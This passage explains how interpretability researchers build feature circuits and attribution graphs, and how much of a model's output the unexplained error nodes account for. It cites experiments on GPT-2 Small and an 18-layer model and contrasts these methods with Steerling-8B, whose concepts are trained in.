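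Researchers also connect features from different layers into diagrams of how a model reaches an answer. A feature circuit shows which features influence one another across a set of similar prompts, and an attribution graph does this for a single prompt. Both can include the error at each layer as a separate node. In an attribution graph, an error node has arrows to later features and the output but none leading into it, because the graph doesn't explain where the error came from.

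For example, a graph might show that features for "Texas" and "capital" raise the score for "Austin" by 3 and 2 points, and that an error node raises it by 4. The contributions add up to 9 points, but the error node's 4 points, almost half of the score, are unexplained.

Marks, Rager and colleagues, who developed feature circuits, found that removing the errors from the main hidden state severely disrupted the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers measured this dependence more directly for attribution graphs by replacing parts of an 18-layer model with readable features and leaving out the errors. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. With the errors restored, it matched the original exactly on the prompt under study, as the construction guarantees.

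The readable part of a graph can also differ from other accounts of the same calculation. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a test on GPT-2 Small, a much older language model, using a task that involves choosing a larger number. The features were relevant and readable, and some tracked whether a number was odd or even, but the graphs differed in places from the mechanism earlier researchers had found in the same model.

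Autoencoders and attribution graphs explain a model that has already been trained. Adding the error back restores the original model, so the explanation doesn't reduce its accuracy, and researchers can measure what the features miss by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the error. Steerling-8B has no original model to restore, because its hidden states, concepts and remainder were trained together. Its developers can therefore train the network to rely less on the remainder, which an autoencoder can't do to a frozen model, but any resulting loss of accuracy is built into the model.
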